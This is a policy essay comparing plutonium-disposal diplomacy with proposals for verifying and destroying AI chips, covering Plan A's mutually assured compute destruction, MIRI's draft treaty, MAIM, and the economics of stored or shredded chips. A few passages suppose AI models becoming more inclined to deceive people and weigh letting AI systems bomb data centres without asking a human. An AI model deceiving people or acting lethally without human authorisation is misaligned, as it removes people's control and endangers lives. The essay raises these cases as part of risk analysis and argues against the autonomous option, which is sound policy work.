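In April 2016, President Putin criticized the new plan to dilute and store the plutonium, saying it would "preserve what is known as the breakout potential" because the United States could retrieve the material and use it in weapons again. IPFM's *Russia raises concerns about changes in U.S. plutonium disposition plan* (2016), from an international panel of experts on weapons materials, reproduces his remarks. A spokesman for Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation, argued that only a change in the plutonium's isotopes was irreversible, since "any chemical method is reversible".

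The Department of Energy replied that digging up and purifying the plutonium would take too much effort and money to be worthwhile (Reif 2016, *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement*). Russia judged disposal by whether the material had changed, while the United States judged it by how hard the material would be to recover.

| Method | Weapons-grade isotopes | Main obstacle to recovery |
|---|---|---|
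| MOX fuel in American water-cooled reactors | Changed | Intense radiation |
| Fuel in Russian fast reactors | Changed | Intense radiation, until Russia reprocesses the fuel |
| Immobilisation with radioactive waste (2000 option) | Unchanged | Intense radiation |
| Dilution and burial | Unchanged | Inert material and 650 metres of rock and salt |

Russia was right that dilution leaves the isotopes unchanged. But so does immobilisation, which the original agreement allowed, so changing the isotopes can't have been essential to disposal in 2000. IPFM suggests a better argument for Russia, which is that diluted plutonium would lack the radiation barrier that immobilised plutonium would have had.

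That barrier is mainly useful against thieves. A government with a reprocessing plant can extract plutonium from used fuel, and Russia routinely does. *Two Steps Forward for Nuclear Fuel* (Shanahan, 2026) reposted a Breakthrough Institute article reporting that Rosatom had loaded the BN-800 with plutonium recycled for a second time. Lyman and von Hippel point out that Russia also planned to reprocess its disposal fuel, which the agreement permitted once all 34 tonnes had been through a reactor. They saw "little technical merit" in the Russian position, since the plutonium left over from the BN-800 would still be usable in weapons.

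The American government would also have had little reason to dig up the buried plutonium. It has thousands of plutonium cores in storage in Texas, which it could put into warheads far more easily than material recovered from a salt mine. Reopening the repository and removing tonnes of material would also be hard to hide from satellites. The American case seems stronger overall, though Russia had a legitimate complaint that the United States was preparing to do something other than what it had promised.

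Lyman and von Hippel suggested a cheap way to meet Russia's demand. The United States could mix its plutonium with about 7 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium that Japan owned and kept in Britain. If the American plutonium contained 6 percent Pu-240 and 94 percent Pu-239, the new ratio of Pu-240 to Pu-239 would be:

(34 × 6% + 7 × 23.2%) ÷ (34 × 94% + 7 × 56.6%) ≈ 0.102

This is just above the limit of 0.10, so the mixture would no longer count as weapons-grade. It would still work in a bomb, and there would be 41 tonnes of it instead of 34. The limit is easy to measure, but crossing it barely changes the danger.

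### How the agreement ended

In the spring of 2016, a compromise still looked possible. A Russian expert said Moscow would accept the new method if it was assured that nobody could reverse the process, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia Could OK New U.S. Plutonium Disposition Plan* (2016). Putin had not ruled out an amendment. But formal talks never began, because Russia was waiting to see whether Congress would force the department to finish the fuel plant.

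On 3 October 2016, Putin suspended the agreement, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its inability to meet its obligations. To resume, Russia wanted the United States to:

- lift its sanctions and pay for the damage they had done
- repeal the Magnitsky Act, which penalises Russians suspected of human rights abuses
- cut its forces in countries that had joined NATO since September 2000

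The Carnegie Endowment (2016) observed that most of these demands were unrelated to the agreement, but also that the United States had put money and technical convenience ahead of its disarmament commitments.

The sanctions and the change of disposal method probably both mattered. Russia suspended two other nuclear agreements the same month in retaliation for sanctions, one on research and one on converting research reactors, so the plutonium agreement might have collapsed even if the fuel plant had been on schedule. The change of method gave Russia a much better-sounding reason than the sanctions did.

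Neither country began disposal in 2018 as planned. The State Department said that the 2018 start date was a nonbinding target and that neither country had violated the agreement, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia, U.S. Have Not Violated Plutonium Disposal Agreement, State Dept. Says* (2018). On 27 October 2025, Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from the agreement. Russia's foreign ministry said it expired on 6 November, according to TASS's *Russia-US agreement on disposal of weapons-grade plutonium expired on November 6* (2025).

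IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that the agreement never formally entered into force because Russia didn't publish the law ratifying it. The two governments had agreed to apply it provisionally from the date they signed.

Putin's 2016 decree stated that Russia would not use the 34 tonnes for weapons or any other military purpose. IPFM thinks this commitment still applies, since the 2025 law didn't revoke the decree. But Putin could cancel it with another decree, and American inspectors have no right to check whether Russia is complying.

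### What the United States has done since

The American plan changed again in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting and burying plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina. He told it to offer the material to companies as reactor fuel instead. That October, the department invited applications for up to 19 tonnes, according to Wilkins (2025), in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*. (Altman, the head of OpenAI, used to chair one of the interested companies, Oklo.)

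In 2026, the Department of Energy chose Oklo, Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear for negotiations over nearly 20 tonnes of plutonium. The talks began on 27 May and were continuing in late June (Department of Energy, 2026). The companies would have to pay for building, running and dismantling any plant that processes the plutonium. This protects taxpayers from another bill like the one estimated at $48 billion, but a company that runs out of money could leave the government with the plutonium and a contaminated building.

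Oklo's chief executive described the plutonium as a "bridge fuel" until the country can enrich more uranium. Nilsen (2026) reports in *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium* that three Democratic members of Congress had warned in September 2025 that giving the plutonium to companies would increase the risk of weapons spreading to other states or terrorists. They said the transfer would also make it harder to discourage other countries from using plutonium. Lyman still thinks burial is the safest choice.

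In September 2026, the campaign groups demanded an environmental review and threatened to sue. They noted that the department had decided in March to restart HB-Line, a plant in South Carolina, to help make MOX fuel from surplus plutonium. In early December, the United States had no fast reactor supplying power, although one was under construction in Wyoming. Companies that want to use the fuel in fast reactors may therefore have to wait.

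The United States has thus returned to the approach it abandoned in 2018, which would change the plutonium's mix of isotopes as Russia had wanted. But Russia no longer has an agreement that would let it check how much plutonium goes through a reactor, or for how long.

### A disposal test for chips

A chip agreement could run into the same argument. If a country promised to destroy a million accelerators but smashed only their circuit boards, it could say the chips no longer work, and its rival could reply that a workshop can move the intact processors to new boards. Breaking the boards is like diluting plutonium, because the dangerous part survives. Shredding the processors is closer to what Russia wanted, and it goes further than changing plutonium's isotopes because a shredded processor can't calculate anything.

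The parties could define disposal by how hard it is to undo. For example, a chip might count as destroyed only if repairing it would cost more and take longer than making a new one. The same test should cover its high-bandwidth memory, which a country might salvage from scrap. The Chemical Weapons Convention's phrase "essentially irreversible" would be too vague by itself for governments that distrust each other.

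They could then try the test on real scrap before signing. Each side would give the other's engineers 3,000 randomly chosen destroyed chips to try to get working again. If the engineers revived none, both sides could be about 95 percent confident that a similar effort would recover fewer than one chip in a thousand, or fewer than 1,000 from a stock of a million. Someone might find a better method later, so the agreement should require inspectors to keep the scrap or supervise its melting.

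Shredding chips is cheap, so a country that has agreed to it is unlikely to face costs like those of the American fuel plant. The danger is greater if the agreement relies on technology that nobody has yet built on a large scale, such as inference-only replacement chips or a way to slow existing chips permanently. If the technology costs ten times the estimate, the owner will want to switch to something cheaper, and its rival may suspect that it wants to keep the chips.

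The parties could approve several methods at the start and let either country switch among them after giving notice. Every method would have to pass the same test, because otherwise an owner could pick the one that was easiest to reverse. The parties could give a technical panel a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, to decide whether a method not on the list passes. A majority vote would prevent one country from blocking the decision, although the United States and China might both refuse to let a panel overrule them. They could instead agree that the owner has to shred the chips if the panel deadlocks.

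The chips would have to stay switched off and sealed during any such review, because a million running chips could complete the example run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP four times in 60 days.

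## Keeping chips that a rival can disable or destroy

A country could finish a banned training run while a panel was still arguing about it, unless someone could stop its chips. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would give that power to the country's main rival. The United States and China would keep building data centres, but each could disable or destroy the other's new chips if the agreement collapsed. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), after the nuclear doctrine in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still strike back.

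### The order of steps

Plan A starts with a pause. In *Executive summary*, a reader's digest of the plan, hardlyworking1 says both countries would declare their AI chips and stop all new training, probably by limiting the chips to inference. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would then take control of the chips. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, so the governments would order them to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check. They would trace existing chips through manufacturers' customer records and the electricity use of large data centres. The chips would then go to licensed sites that the other country can inspect.

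The monitoring is meant to cover at least 98.5 percent of each country's chips and would cost little compared with the data centres. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

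Under Plan A, training would resume after long negotiations, with "total research transparency". Companies would publish their algorithms, training methods and live logs from their research data centres, while customers' conversations stayed private. Plan A therefore permits large training runs that MIRI's draft treaty would ban, but it forbids an intelligence explosion.

Hidden chips matter less if other chips keep running. The AI Futures Project imagines a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the example run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. But the world in this scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, half of them doing AI research, so the secret project would be far behind. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that it would take more than a decade before hidden chips could produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive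 advantage.

### Which chips a rival could destroy

The threat of destruction covers only data centres built after the deal. Destroying them is meant to remove the extra computing power that Davidson warns about, so that a new race would start at roughly the original pace.

Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, as Davidson notes in his Forethought article. These would match what it had before the deal, so the United States would hold 80 percent of the 200 million H100-equivalents in storage, or 160 million. Once running again, those could in theory complete the example run in a little over two hours, although nobody knows how to spread one run over that many chips. MACD could therefore undo the growth in computing power since the deal, but the countries would still have as much as they had when fear led them to sign it.

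### Permission codes

One way to give a rival control is to build chips that stop working unless the rival regularly sends them a code. Each code could name the chip and the period when it may run, and the rival could sign the code with a secret key. The chip would check the signature and shut down when the period ended. The owner couldn't forge a new code without the key.

It is difficult to choose how long each code should last. If a code lasted 30 days, a country that had just received one could complete the example run twice on a million chips. If it lasted an hour, the rival could stop a cheater quickly, but a software fault or a cut cable could also shut down much of the owner's economy within an hour.

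The owner holds the chips, so it could also try to remove the lock. Davidson warns that a defector might do this secretly before breaking the deal. Locked chips also remain intact, so if the owner's engineers found a way around the lock a month later, the owner could use all of them again.

One advantage of disabling chips by withholding codes is that the rival can correct a mistake by sending codes again, whereas bombing a data centre cannot be undone.

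### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

Because someone might hack the codes, Kokotajlo would add a cruder method. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could send troops to seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips first to stop the enemy from taking them, which would work just as well.

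Davidson wants to make war less likely. Many American data centres are in Northern Virginia, near Washington, and a Chinese missile attack there could easily start a world war. A raid in Mongolia might not, although he admits it still could. He adds that the owner would have to keep its forces well away from the sites. Otherwise, it could fly in troops to hold off attackers while its AI systems finished their work.

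A commenter on the plan put the capacity of Mongolia's electricity grid at about 2 gigawatts. At the H100's efficiency, 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 140 gigawatts. Newer chips use less power for the same amount of computing, but Plan A expects far more than 100 million H100-equivalents. An author from the AI Futures Project replied that AI will need new power plants wherever the data centres go, so companies might as well build them in Mongolia. That may be true, but Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so heavy equipment would have to cross one of them. China could therefore hold up American construction long before any dispute about cheating.

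The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, doubted that Canadians would want data centres that a foreign power might attack. Kokotajlo answered that another country could host them instead. He thinks several would be keen to host them in return for money, a view into the data centres and perhaps part ownership. The host could also seize or destroy the chips, so the owner would have to trust one more government.

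### MIRI's treaty and deterrence by sabotage

MIRI's draft relies more on inspection, and its Article VII lets a technical secretariat choose the methods. Destruction is only a last resort against a country that keeps violating the treaty. The draft doesn't require anyone to move data centres abroad or give a rival control over working chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres. The paper argues that the major powers are already in this position because large AI projects are easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, the paper suggests agreeing on which responses count as more serious, building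 data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside. In the discussion of Plan A, Hendrycks called MAIM the more general idea behind MACD, and the Plan A team agreed to cite it.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| What might lead to destruction | An intelligence explosion, or loss of trust in the deal | Persistent violation | A bid for dominance |
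| Main means | Withheld codes, seizure of sites abroad | Attack on declared sites | Cyberattack, then physical attack |
| Milder steps first | Ordinary diplomatic pressure | Inspections | Covert sabotage |

MAIM gives a rival the clearest range of responses, including spoiling a training run without destroying any chips. But a government that can't see into a data centre may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Plan A would give it much better information and a way to act that is less likely to kill anyone.

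### Whether anyone would notice in time

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that AI has no equivalent of the radar that can detect nuclear missiles in flight. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree about what is dangerous. Nuclear deterrence would have been far less stable if it had depended on a panel of such experts to decide whether missiles were on their way.

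Kokotajlo proposes publishing the research logs as the work happens. If auditors visit only once a month, companies can do what they like between visits, and a small team of auditors might mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. If the logs were public, competing companies and foreign governments could read them too, and would have every reason to report dangerous training.

The threat to disable or destroy chips should work well against a sudden, obvious change, but less well against many small ones. Another commenter on the plan imagined an Indian company publishing a vague account of a new training method. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the resulting models are somewhat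 more inclined to deceive people. No president would destroy a large part of the economy over that, so the threat does little to stop companies from reaching a dangerous point gradually.

A defector might also hide its research inside work that looks permitted. One participant in the discussion with the AI Futures Project noted that the plan specifies how confident inspectors should be about the amount of computing they have verified, but gives no similar figure for how much secret research could pass through the monitored channels.

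### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Davidson worries most that nobody would actually destroy a cheater's chips. Fear of retaliation stops a country from launching a nuclear attack first, but under MACD it would stop a country from punishing a cheater, because the country would lose its own data centres in return. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American chips and lose its own new ones, or keep its new chips and join the race.

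The rival might have to destroy more than chips. If the defector's factories survived, it could soon replace its chips, and if only its robots survived, they could rebuild the factories. Plan A would therefore put factories and robots in special zones that the rival could also destroy. Davidson argues that by the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He expects companies to lobby against that much harder than Nvidia lobbied against export controls.

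Kokotajlo agrees that the loss would be enormous, but he considers this an advantage because he doesn't want governments to destroy each other's computing power over a tariff. A rival would accept the loss to stop a project that was frightening enough. Otherwise, the two sides would use ordinary diplomacy.

Destroying the chips would do more harm as the AI economy grew, whether or not AI became more dangerous. Suppose a country would lose a tenth of everything it values if it lost its data centres, and all of it in an AI catastrophe. Destroying the chips would be worthwhile if that lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points. If the country came to depend on AI so much that it would lose half of everything, the reduction would have to exceed 50 points. The threat to destroy the chips would therefore become less believable as the plan succeeded economically, just when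 the growing stock of chips would make an intelligence explosion faster.

The threat would also be less believable from China than from the United States. In Davidson's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent. If only the chips in cold storage survived, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. Punishing an American violation would therefore weaken China's position in the race, particularly if the Americans had already copied their new model's weights to somewhere safe.

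When Rodriguez raised this problem, Kokotajlo described how it might happen. A new president favours AI, American companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence, and other countries are doubtful but not frightened enough to act. The United States calls their bluff. Kokotajlo thinks the world would still be better off than it is now, since people would have had several more years to study the risks, and the other countries would presumably have judged those risks fairly low.

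That reply works only if governments judge the risk correctly, and what worries Kokotajlo most about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He finds Davidson's objection reasonable and says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in algorithms. He still prefers to let computing power grow, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra chips would also let developers use safer methods that need, say, ten times as much computation.

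### Mistakes and blackmail

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could decide instead, bombing data centres when they detected a violation, without asking a human. This would remove human hesitation, but it would make false alarms much more dangerous. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe it. If two countries each had an automatic system with a 1 percent chance of a false trigger each year, the chance of at least one false trigger in ten years would be about 18 percent. The plan would also need trustworthy AI systems before researchers knew how to build them.

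A government might also use the threat for its own ends. The critical review of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips. China, in turn, might fear an unstable American president. Kokotajlo relies on the prospect of heavy losses to prevent such abuse, but this works only if both sides would suffer about equally, and they may not.

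### Who decides

Plan A says little about how the two governments would settle a disagreement before it escalated. In one episode of its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the American president calls Xi. They bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critical review asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It argues that countries sign agreements largely to get rules for settling disputes, such as those of the World Trade Organization, and that any rule acceptable to Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

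An author from the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought transparency and MACD would be a significant improvement even if governments had to improvise case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing, because they would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for the definite danger that their greatest rival could cripple their economy.

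Permission codes could allow a milder penalty. A country might withhold them from one data centre for a day, and the agreement could list the violations that justify doing so. The rules would have to be strict, because a penalty that is easy to impose could also be used to apply pressure in a trade dispute.

This arrangement gets harder when more than two powers have advanced AI. If Europe caught up, the United States might be able to destroy some of its data centres and China others. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the ones it could reach, and Davidson warns that China and Europe could instead start an intelligence explosion together. Kokotajlo would give the ability to destroy chips to the major powers but not to North Korea. He told 80,000 Hours that negotiations over who gets this ability could very plausibly fail.

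## What idle or destroyed chips cost

Plan A's threat to destroy data centres is credible only if a government would accept losing them. Governments that agreed to shred or store chips would accept a similar loss in peacetime. In 2026 that loss would have been unusually large, because customers wanted more computing than the factories could supply.

### The stock and its value

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. Epoch AI later found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million at the end of 2026. Adding up the quarterly production estimates used earlier gives almost the same total.

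Chips are only part of what a data centre costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and the other $14 billion pays for things that would remain if the chips were destroyed, such as the building, the land and the electrical equipment. Epoch AI's newer *The finances of AI* estimates $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site, and its yearly cost figures imply that about $21 billion of that goes on servers. By these estimates, roughly 55 to 68 percent of the investment is in hardware that an agreement might destroy.

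Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If 55 to 68 percent of that bought the 32 million H100-equivalents added during the year, each cost between $17,000 and $21,000, including its server. That is less than the $31,000 or so that an H100 cost in 2025, because newer chips deliver more computing per dollar. At $20,000 each, replacing the whole stock would cost about $1 trillion, roughly one year of AI capital spending. The buildings and power supply might be worth another $500 billion.

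Most of the loss would fall on a few American companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It also found that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If both countries destroyed 90 percent of their chips, American owners would lose hardware worth about $650 billion and Chinese owners about $90 billion.

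AI companies also earn a lot from their chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. In the third quarter the company spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing over the year.

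The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest seems to go to smaller AI companies, image and video generation, biology, robotics, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. A deal that destroyed most chips would take chips from many owners who had never trained a frontier model.

### How fast a stored chip loses value

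A stored chip loses value as better ones come onto the market. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the price of a given amount of computing falls 30 percent a year. At that rate, a chip stored for five years would have about 17 percent (0.7⁵) of its original replacement value.

Epoch AI says chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which means a buyer gets 1.3 times as much computing for the same money. The price of a given amount of computing therefore falls by 1 − 1/1.3, or 23 percent a year, not 30 percent. A longer comparison gives a faster fall. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which works out to a price fall of about 33 percent a year over nine years.

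| Yearly fall in the price of computing | Value left after 5 years | Value left after 10 years | A $20,000 chip after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 percent | 27 percent | 7 percent | $5,400 |
| 30 percent | 17 percent | 3 percent | $3,400 |
| 33 percent | 13 percent | 2 percent | $2,700 |

So 30 percent is a reasonable middle figure for the price of new chips. Rents for old ones have followed it much less closely. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. In price lists IntuitionLabs checked, Amazon's rate for reserved H100s rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026.

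Rental prices have held up worse for older chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the median advertised price for three generations of chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour, about 22 percent a year, while the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The medians depend on who is advertising, so they are only a rough guide. Still, an owner who put an H100 in storage in late 2024 could apparently have rented it out two years later for at least as much.

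A chip taken out of storage might be hard to sell, even while chips of the same model are still in use elsewhere. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, found that H200s already in data centres were fully used while new ones were hardly selling. Combined sales of H100s and H200s outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia was left with about 700,000 H200s in stock. Presumably a company with free space and power would rather install the newest chips than unsold H200s or chips from storage, but has no reason to remove old ones that still earn money.

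### Wear in service and in storage

Epoch AI notes that accelerators last "several years" in service and that the exact figure is disputed. Its data-centre cost model charges 24 percent of the price of servers and networking to each year, which implies a life of between five and six years at ordinary interest rates. A one-gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

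Some chips last longer than that. Nvidia executives said in February 2026 that much of the company's six-year-old hardware was sold out in the cloud, and Google has said that even its eight-year-old chips are fully used, according to IFP. This suggests that owners usually keep chips until better ones are available, though it doesn't show how many others from the same batches have failed.

There is much less evidence about storage, and nobody seems to have published a test of accelerators that spent years switched off. The chips should keep well. In use, current slowly shifts the metal in a chip's wiring, and repeated heating and cooling strains the solder joints, but neither happens to a chip that is off and kept at a steady temperature. The risks are moisture, corrosion from coolant left in the pipes, and ageing of the batteries, fans and power supplies, though most of these parts are cheap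 to replace. Software could be a bigger problem, because the manufacturer may have stopped supporting the chip by the time it is used again.

Governments could estimate how many stored chips fail by having the owner switch on 300 randomly chosen ones each year with inspectors present. If all of them worked, both sides could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the stock had failed. The test would also stop an owner who had taken chips from claiming later that they had failed in storage.

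### The cost for one chip

Destroying a chip and storing it for five years cost the owner nearly the same, because in both cases it earns nothing. All that storage saves is what the chip is worth at the end, minus the cost of guarding it. The next table compares the options for one H100 over five years, assuming:

- a replacement price of $20,000 and five years of service left
- rent of $2.35 an hour, all year round, or about $20,600 in the first year
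- electricity at 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, the average in Epoch AI's model, which comes to about $1,000 a year including cooling
- guarding at $100 a year, enough to pay 500 people $200,000 each to look after a million chips
- monitoring equipment that adds 3 percent to the price of the chip, and checks that use up 5 percent of its output

The guarding cost and the lost output are guesses. The 3 percent is based on Astral Codex Ten's guess of "a few percent" for all of Plan A's chip rules. In the first column of figures, better chips keep being made, and rents and replacement prices fall 30 percent a year. In the second, production stops, and rents and prices stay level.

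| Option | Average yearly cost if better chips keep coming | Average yearly cost if production stops |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | $10,400 | $19,600 |
| Storage in a warehouse | $9,800 | $15,700 |
| Storage in the racks | $11,800 | $17,700 |
| Monitored use | $700 | $1,200 |

Storing chips in their racks costs more than destroying them as long as better chips keep coming out. The sealed servers take up a building and a grid connection that cost roughly $2,000 a year per chip and that another owner might have used. That extra cost would largely disappear if the agreement left many data centres empty.

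Monitored use is so much cheaper that the guesses hardly affect the comparison. Even if checks used up a fifth of the chip's output, the total cost would be about $2,400 a year, assuming rents fall. The result could change if the monitoring is not ready, because the owner would then bear the cost of storage instead.

The rent is less certain. At $2.35 an hour, an H100 earns its replacement price in about a year, which is a sign of shortage and unlikely to last. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had an average of about a million H100-equivalents. That works out to around $16,000 each for the year, or $1.80 an hour, as a rough check on what large customers pay.

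A training ban would also remove some of the demand for chips. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving users and research, including training. The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. If they divided their computing as OpenAI did, a complete ban on research and training would have freed about 3 million H100-equivalents, around a fifth of those running worldwide. Customers waiting for capacity would take some of them, but rents would probably fall.

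These figures are also for one chip, and they can't simply be multiplied by the number of chips in the whole stock. The first chips removed would be those doing the least valuable work. Removing more would end work that people would pay much more to keep.

### If nobody makes new chips

If chip production stopped, stored chips would stay valuable because no better chips would replace them. They would also become the only spares as the chips in use gradually failed. The $20,000 in the table is probably too low for that case, since buyers could no longer order new chips.

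Chip failures would also matter more strategically under a production halt. Suppose two countries each keep a million chips, one running approved work and the other in sealed storage, and a fifth of the running chips fail each year. After five years, the first country would have about 328,000 left and would need 44 days for the example training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. After ten years, it would have 107,000 and need 135 days. The second country would still need two weeks, plus the time to set its chips up again. Running the chips would therefore slowly get rid of them while they earned back their cost. However, better algorithms could easily cancel this effect, and if only one chip in twenty failed each year, three quarters would survive the first five years.

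A chip can also lose its commercial value while staying useful for banned training. Under the hardwired pause, inference-only chips would keep improving while training-capable ones did not, so an old H100 would become nearly worthless for serving customers but remain as good as any chip available for banned training. Governments could then buy the old chips cheaply and shred them. If they waited for companies to retire the chips, a government planning to cheat could buy them cheaply too.

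Owners who had to destroy AI chips under a halt would want to salvage the memory, which makes up 63 percent of a chip's component cost, according to Epoch AI. Letting them do so would help anyone who was hiding processors but lacked memory for them.

### What the income does to an agreement

One commenter on the deal to destroy chips thought warheads were a bad comparison because warheads beyond what a country needs for deterrence contribute nothing to its economy, apart from any uranium it can turn into fuel, while even very old GPUs can do useful civilian work. The rental figures support this. The chips' usefulness is a good reason not to shred them if inspectors can monitor them, but a weak one if they can't.

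Supporters of monitored use can also argue that income gives owners a reason to keep to the deal, as fuel payments did for Russia. An owner of a million chips, each earning about $10,000 a year, would have $10 billion a year to lose. But the income deters cheating only if cheating would end it. A company that cheated might lose its licence and all its customers. A government that left the agreement could keep using the chips on its soil to serve its own population, so it would lose mainly foreign business and future deliveries.

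The same income creates pressure to loosen the rules. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in a single quarter while demand for coding models surged, so a company whose chips may run only old models can estimate fairly well how much a new one would earn. It would also have the money to lobby for permission to train it. Storage seems politically worse, because owners of stored chips earn nothing from them but would profit immediately if the rules changed. Owners who had been compensated for destroyed chips would have less to lobby for, although chip makers would still want to sell them new ones.

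### The market shock

Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that investment stopped, builders, electricians and equipment makers would lose work at once. The commenter who proposed dismantling the chip supply chain accepted that share prices would crash and that compensating the companies would be expensive, but seems optimistic in not expecting huge effects outside the AI industry.

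Lenders would also be at risk. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI also forecast that their investment would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that invest more than they take in have to borrow or draw on savings. If a government ordered them to shred the hardware, they would lose the income that was supposed to repay their debts.

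Closing the factories would affect much more than AI. IFP cites an estimate that AI takes about 60 percent of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026, and that most of the rest goes to customers such as Apple and Qualcomm, which make phone processors. TSMC says its recent processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, so nobody could scrap the machines that make accelerators and keep the ones that make phone chips. Replying to the proposal, Kokotajlo imagined an economy that had recovered by 2040 because people had learned to live without computers.

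Destroying chips while the factories stay open would be a much smaller shock, and governments could soften it by setting the compensation before announcing the deal. Paying $20,000 for each of 45 million H100-equivalents would cost $900 billion. If the deal also stopped new AI data centres, companies would save about that much every year, but taxpayers would pay the compensation.
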